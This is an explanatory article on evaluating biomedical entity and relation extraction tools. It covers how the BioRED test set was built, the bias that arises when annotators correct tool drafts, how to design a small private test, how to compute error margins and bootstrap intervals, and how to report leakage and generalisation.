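The organisers of BioCreative VIII needed fresh data in 2023 because all 600 BioRED abstracts and their labels were already public. In *The biomedical relationship corpus of the BioRED track*, Islamaj, Wei and colleagues describe making a new test set of 400 abstracts. They chose open-access articles published between September 2022 and March 2023, from as many journals as possible. They also tried to match the original 600 in the number of entities and relations per article.

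The new abstracts only roughly match the old ones. They average 15.1 relations each, compared with 10.8, and 4.4 variant mentions, compared with 2.3.

The organisers also favoured abstracts rich in entities and relations, which gives more items to score per hour of annotation. A random PubMed abstract contains fewer of both but may offer just as many chances for a false positive, so precision could be lower on ordinary abstracts than on this test set.

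Eight curators at the US National Library of Medicine did the annotation between April and August 2023, with two curators on each abstract. They worked in three rounds:

1. Each curator annotated alone.
2. Each reviewed both sets of annotations without knowing who their partner was.
3. The partners learned each other's identity and discussed the abstract until they agreed on everything.

They did this first for entities, then again for relations after the organisers had redistributed the abstracts to new pairs.

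The organisers also let contestants practise on the old BioRED test set, but hid its 100 abstracts among 900 others and masked the article identifiers. The scoring program ignored the other 900. Hiding the test abstracts discouraged contestants from looking up the answers but couldn't prevent it, because they could search the public BioRED files for an abstract's text.

The final test was much better protected. The organisers hid the 400 new abstracts in a set of 10,000, and the labels for those 400 weren't public anywhere. A team that wanted to annotate the test by hand, or tune its system by reading the test abstracts, would have had to work through 25 times as many abstracts as the organisers scored.

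Islamaj and colleagues then ran the same method on the old and new test sets, giving it the correct entities each time. These are the F1 scores:

| What the method had to get right | Old 100 abstracts | New 400 abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| The related pair | 75.8 | 74.3 |
| The pair and the type of relation | 58.2 | 51.9 |
| The pair, the type and whether the finding is new | 48.3 | 38.9 |

The method found related pairs almost equally well in both sets, and most of the drop in score came from classifying their relations. Newer subject matter or a change of annotators could explain this. Three people with a background in biomedical informatics annotated the old relations, and they may have distinguished relation types differently from the library's curators. Having the curators re-annotate some of the old abstracts would help to separate the two explanations.

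### When gold annotations begin as a tool's output

The library's curators corrected draft annotations, which PubTator Central produced for the entities and BioREx produced for the relations. Many corpus makers work this way to save time, but doubtful answers that annotators leave unchanged favour the tool that made the draft.

Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, measured this effect with two parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences. They made three sets of gold annotations for the same 360 sentences. For one set, one person annotated each sentence and another corrected the result. For the other two, people corrected the output of a parser without knowing where the draft came from. The table shows the percentage of words each parser linked to the right word with the right label.

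| Gold annotations | Turbo parser | RBG parser |
|---|---|---|
| Human draft, corrected | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Turbo's output, corrected | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| RBG's output, corrected | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The two parsers score almost the same on the human annotations, but each leads by 3 to 4 points on gold annotations made from its own output. Each also gains 2 to 3 points when the draft came from the other parser, presumably because the two make some of the same mistakes. Drafts from a tool outside the comparison would therefore be fairer, but they could still raise every score.

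Another annotator judged the disagreements between the human-based and parser-based sets and preferred the human-based link between words 61% to 64% of the time. So at least some of the extra points came from errors that the correctors had missed, even though they had months of annotation practice.

The effect also occurs with language models. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers label the themes of conversations about local issues, some of them with suggestions from a model. The workers often accepted the suggestions, and the models scored significantly higher against the resulting labels. The suggestions didn't save time. However, labelling themes takes more judgement than labelling disease names, so the bias may be smaller in a biomedical corpus.

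Other studies are more favourable to drafts. Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023), in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, found that drafts made grammatical annotation faster and more consistent without reducing its quality. *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification* reports that drafts sped up the marking of personal details in pathology reports and made little difference to quality, but warns that a different tool might have done harm. These results don't settle whether the labels are *fair*, because two sets of labels can contain the same number of errors while only one set's errors match a particular tool's.

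For BioRED, the risk depends on the layer of annotation:

| Part of BioRED | Entities | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| Original 600 abstracts | Earlier annotations and PubTator output, corrected | Annotated from scratch, except chemical-disease relations from BC5CDR |
| New 400 abstracts | PubTator Central output, corrected | BioREx output, corrected |

(Almeida, Jonker and colleagues (2024), in *Towards discovery*, state that the annotators of the original abstracts used PubTator 3. This is probably a slip, since PubTator 3 finds names with AIONER, whose developers trained it on BioRED.)

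High agreement between annotators is weak reassurance when they all corrected the same drafts. Luo and colleagues report 97% agreement on entities, but some of that may come from PubTator, which produced the drafts. The annotators agreed on 78% of relations, which they mostly annotated from scratch. Relations are also harder to annotate, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure the effect of the drafts.

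A better check is to score the draft against the finished annotations, as *PGxCorpus, a manually annotated corpus for pharmacogenomics* does for its entity drafts. Recall was 64% even when partial matches counted and entity types were ignored, so annotators had added about a third of the final annotations.

The same can be done roughly for BioREx. On the 400 new abstracts, with the correct entities supplied, 77% of the pairs it marked as related were right, and it found 75% of the pairs in the gold annotations. When the type of relation must also be right, both figures fall below 58%. If the organisers tested the version that made the drafts, the curators rejected nearly a quarter of its pairs and added many of their own, so they didn't just approve its output.

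BioREx may still have benefited in doubtful cases. It beat the organisers' simpler baseline by 5 points on pairs with types, and the published scores don't show whether the drafts contributed to that lead. The best contest entry scored 2 points higher than BioREx, so any benefit was too small to put it first.

For the entities there is only indirect evidence. Islamaj and colleagues ran their relation method on the new abstracts with names from PubTator Central and then from PubTator 3. F1 for related pairs was 40.8 with PubTator Central, which had drafted the entities, and 51.5 with its successor. However, PubTator 3 may have learned some of the older tool's annotation patterns from BioRED. A fair comparison with an unrelated tool would need some abstracts that people annotated without a draft.

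*Digital Registrar* (Chow, Chang and colleagues, 2026) included such a control. Pathologists annotated 893 cancer reports with a language model's draft in front of them, and 196 of the same reports without it. Agreement, measured by kappa, which corrects for chance, differed by only 0.015 on average between the two conditions. Anyone copying this design should also score the tool against both sets of labels, to measure directly how many points the draft adds to its score.

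### Steps for a small in-house test

A user who wants to know how well a tool works on their own texts can build a much smaller test:

1. **Draw a random sample of the target texts**, for example from the results of the PubMed search that the tool will process. Don't limit it to documents where a tool found something, because that hides documents where it missed everything.
2. **Compare the sample with the tools' training data** and replace any document that appears there.
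3. **Write the annotation and matching rules** before running any tool. They should cover awkward cases, such as whether "female breast cancer" includes "female".
4. **Have two annotators practise on other documents**, discuss their disagreements and revise the rules.
5. **Have both annotate every test document independently**, without seeing a tool's output. Measure their agreement, then settle the differences.
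6. **Store the labels privately** and score the tools. If the results lead to a change in a tool's settings, the sample has become development data, and the changed tool needs another test.

Lai and colleagues followed a similar procedure when they added directions to BioRED's relations. Two annotators practised on 50 abstracts, reached 90% agreement, and then divided the other 950 between them. Having one person annotate each document is a reasonable way to save work on a large training corpus. In a test set of 50 or 100 abstracts, a second annotator adds little work and catches errors that would otherwise lower the tools' scores.

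The simplest way to measure agreement on names is to compute F1, treating one annotator's marks as the gold annotations and the other's as a tool's output. Suppose one person marks 100 diseases, the other marks 90, and 80 marks are identical. F1 is 2 × 80 / (100 + 90) = 0.84, whichever person counts as the gold standard. *DiMB-RE*, which describes a corpus about diet and gut bacteria, reports F1 for both exact and overlapping matches. If only the exact-match F1 is low, the annotators mostly disagree about where names begin and end, and clearer boundary rules should help.

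Private labels make it harder for others to check the result. Promising to share them on request is unreliable. Kapoor and colleagues cite a survey of 1,792 papers that made this promise, where 93% of authors didn't provide the data. An evaluator can instead publish the annotation rules and the counts for each document immediately, and set a date for releasing the labels. Another option is a scoring site like the one for BioCreative VIII.

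### How many mentions are enough

Suppose the sample has 400 disease mentions and the tool finds 320. Recall is 0.80. If the mentions were independent, the 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 400) = 0.039

or about 0.04 either way. But mentions in the same document tend to be found or missed together. A tool that doesn't recognise an abbreviation may miss it eight times in one abstract. This multiplies the variance by roughly

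1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of mentions per document and ρ is the correlation between the results for two mentions in the same document. With 10 mentions in each of 40 abstracts and a correlation of 0.11, the variance doubles. The margin then grows by a factor of √2, to about 0.055.

Spreading the mentions over more documents reduces the margin. With the same correlation, 400 mentions from 100 documents would have a margin of about 0.045. Annotating a few randomly chosen paragraphs in many full papers is therefore better than annotating every page of a few.

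The number of abstracts needed depends on the entity type. At BioRED's rates, an evaluator would need about 43 abstracts to collect 400 disease mentions, about 174 for 400 variants, and almost 1,400 for 400 cell lines. BioRED's abstracts are unusually rich in entities, so a random sample may have to be larger. For a rare type, the evaluator may have to either accept a wide margin of error or search for documents likely to mention it and limit the claim to such documents.

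There is no equally simple formula for F1, but resampling by document gives an interval for any score:

1. Record the true positives, false positives and false negatives for each document.
2. Draw documents at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original sample. Some will appear twice and others not at all.
3. Add up their counts and calculate F1.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

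Here is a tiny example with four abstracts:

| Abstract | True positives | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| D | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The F1 for all four is 0.79. A draw of A, C, C and D gives 0.70, and a draw of A, B, D and D gives 0.93. The score depends heavily on one difficult abstract, which resampling single mentions would largely hide. (Four documents are far too few for a reliable interval in practice.)

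A comparison of two tools should use the same draws for both and record the difference between their scores for each draw. Documents that are hard for one tool are usually hard for the other, so the difference tends to vary less than two separate intervals would suggest.

Repeated runs and extra questions don't add documents to a test set. Chow and colleagues ran their model 30 times on each report, but took the majority result for each report before calculating the intervals for their classification tasks. BioPulse-QA's 2,280 questions come from only 162 documents, and many are reworded versions of one another.

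### What to report

The REFORMS checklist by Kapoor and colleagues has 32 items. The table below lists the ones that matter most when testing a published extraction tool, and the right-hand column applies them to that case.

| REFORMS item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Data source and sampling (3a, 3b, 3g) | Where the texts came from, how they were sampled, who annotated them, whether the annotators saw a tool's output, and how well the sample represents the target texts |
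| Separation of training and test data (6a) | The exact model version, its training and development corpora, and anything the developers haven't disclosed |
| Duplicates and dependencies (6b) | How the evaluator searched for shared articles and sentences, and how many documents were removed |
| Legitimate inputs (6c) | Any database or list of concepts the tool consults, and whether it contains test answers |
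| Uncertainty (7b) | The interval and the unit of resampling |
| Generalisation and its limits (8a, 8b) | Results on other corpora, and the kinds of text where the claim may not hold |

For item 6b, Kapoor and colleagues warn about "Frankenstein" datasets, which combine sources that already share data. Training on BioRED and BC5CDR together carries that risk. Their example for item 6c is a hospital model that predicted sepsis with antibiotic prescriptions as an input, which doctors usually write after the diagnosis. A relation extractor that looks up test articles in CTD has a similar advantage.

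If some overlap remains, the report should also estimate how much it adds to the score. Korkmaz (2026), in *bioLeak*, presents software that compares a "leaky" analysis with a "guarded" one. His example predicts three-year survival from gene activity in 2,015 ovarian cancer samples from 14 studies. The guarded version, which tested on whole studies left out of training, had an area under the ROC curve of 0.610. The leaky version reached 0.810, but the two differed in three ways, so Korkmaz changed one thing at a time:

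| Change | Score after the change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded analysis | 0.610 | – |
| Stop preselecting 100 genes | 0.682 | 0.072 |
| Split samples at random instead of by study | 0.717 | 0.035 |
| Add three inputs that leak information, including a noisy copy of the outcome | 0.810 | 0.093 |

More than a third of the 0.20 gap came from a change in how the model chose genes, not from leakage, so it would have been wrong to report the whole gap as inflation. The shares also depend on the order of the changes. Korkmaz planted the leaking inputs himself, so the example doesn't show how much leakage to expect in real studies.

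He also compared leaky and guarded versions on identical splits, repeated 20 times, and found an average difference of 0.180, with an interval from 0.172 to 0.186. The interval is narrow because all the repeats use the same patients. It shows how much the difference varies from split to split, and a new group of patients could give a result that differs more.

Even the guarded analysis may not have been completely free of overlap. The software found 21,435 pairs of nearly identical samples with one in the training data and the other in the test data. Korkmaz argues that these didn't inflate the guarded score because samples from one study stay together, but near-copies from different studies could still be split between the training and test data.

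A developer can make the same comparison for an extraction tool by training it twice, once with the shared documents and once with the same number of unrelated ones. The developer should then score both versions on the same test documents, using the same matching rules. Someone who has only the downloaded model can score seen and unseen documents separately, but must report that the two groups may differ in difficulty.

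The wording of the claim should then match the test data. These examples use invented figures:

| Test data | Model wording |
|---|---|
| Seen in training | "The tool found 97% of disease mentions in 1,000 abstracts from its training data. This does not estimate its recall on new text." |
| New documents from the training corpus | "The tool found 80% of disease mentions in 500 held-out abstracts from its training corpus. We expect similar recall on abstracts selected and annotated in the same way." |
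| A corpus unseen by every tool | "The tool found 71% of disease mentions in a corpus that no compared tool had used for training or development. Different annotation rules may account for some of the errors." |
| A fresh sample of the target texts | "In 40 abstracts drawn at random from our search results, the tool found 320 of 400 disease mentions (recall 0.80, 95% margin about 0.055, allowing for clustering within abstracts). We did not test full papers or hospital notes." |
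| Training data undisclosed | "The tool found 85% of disease mentions in this public corpus. We could not establish whether its developers had trained it on these annotations, so its recall on new text may be lower." |
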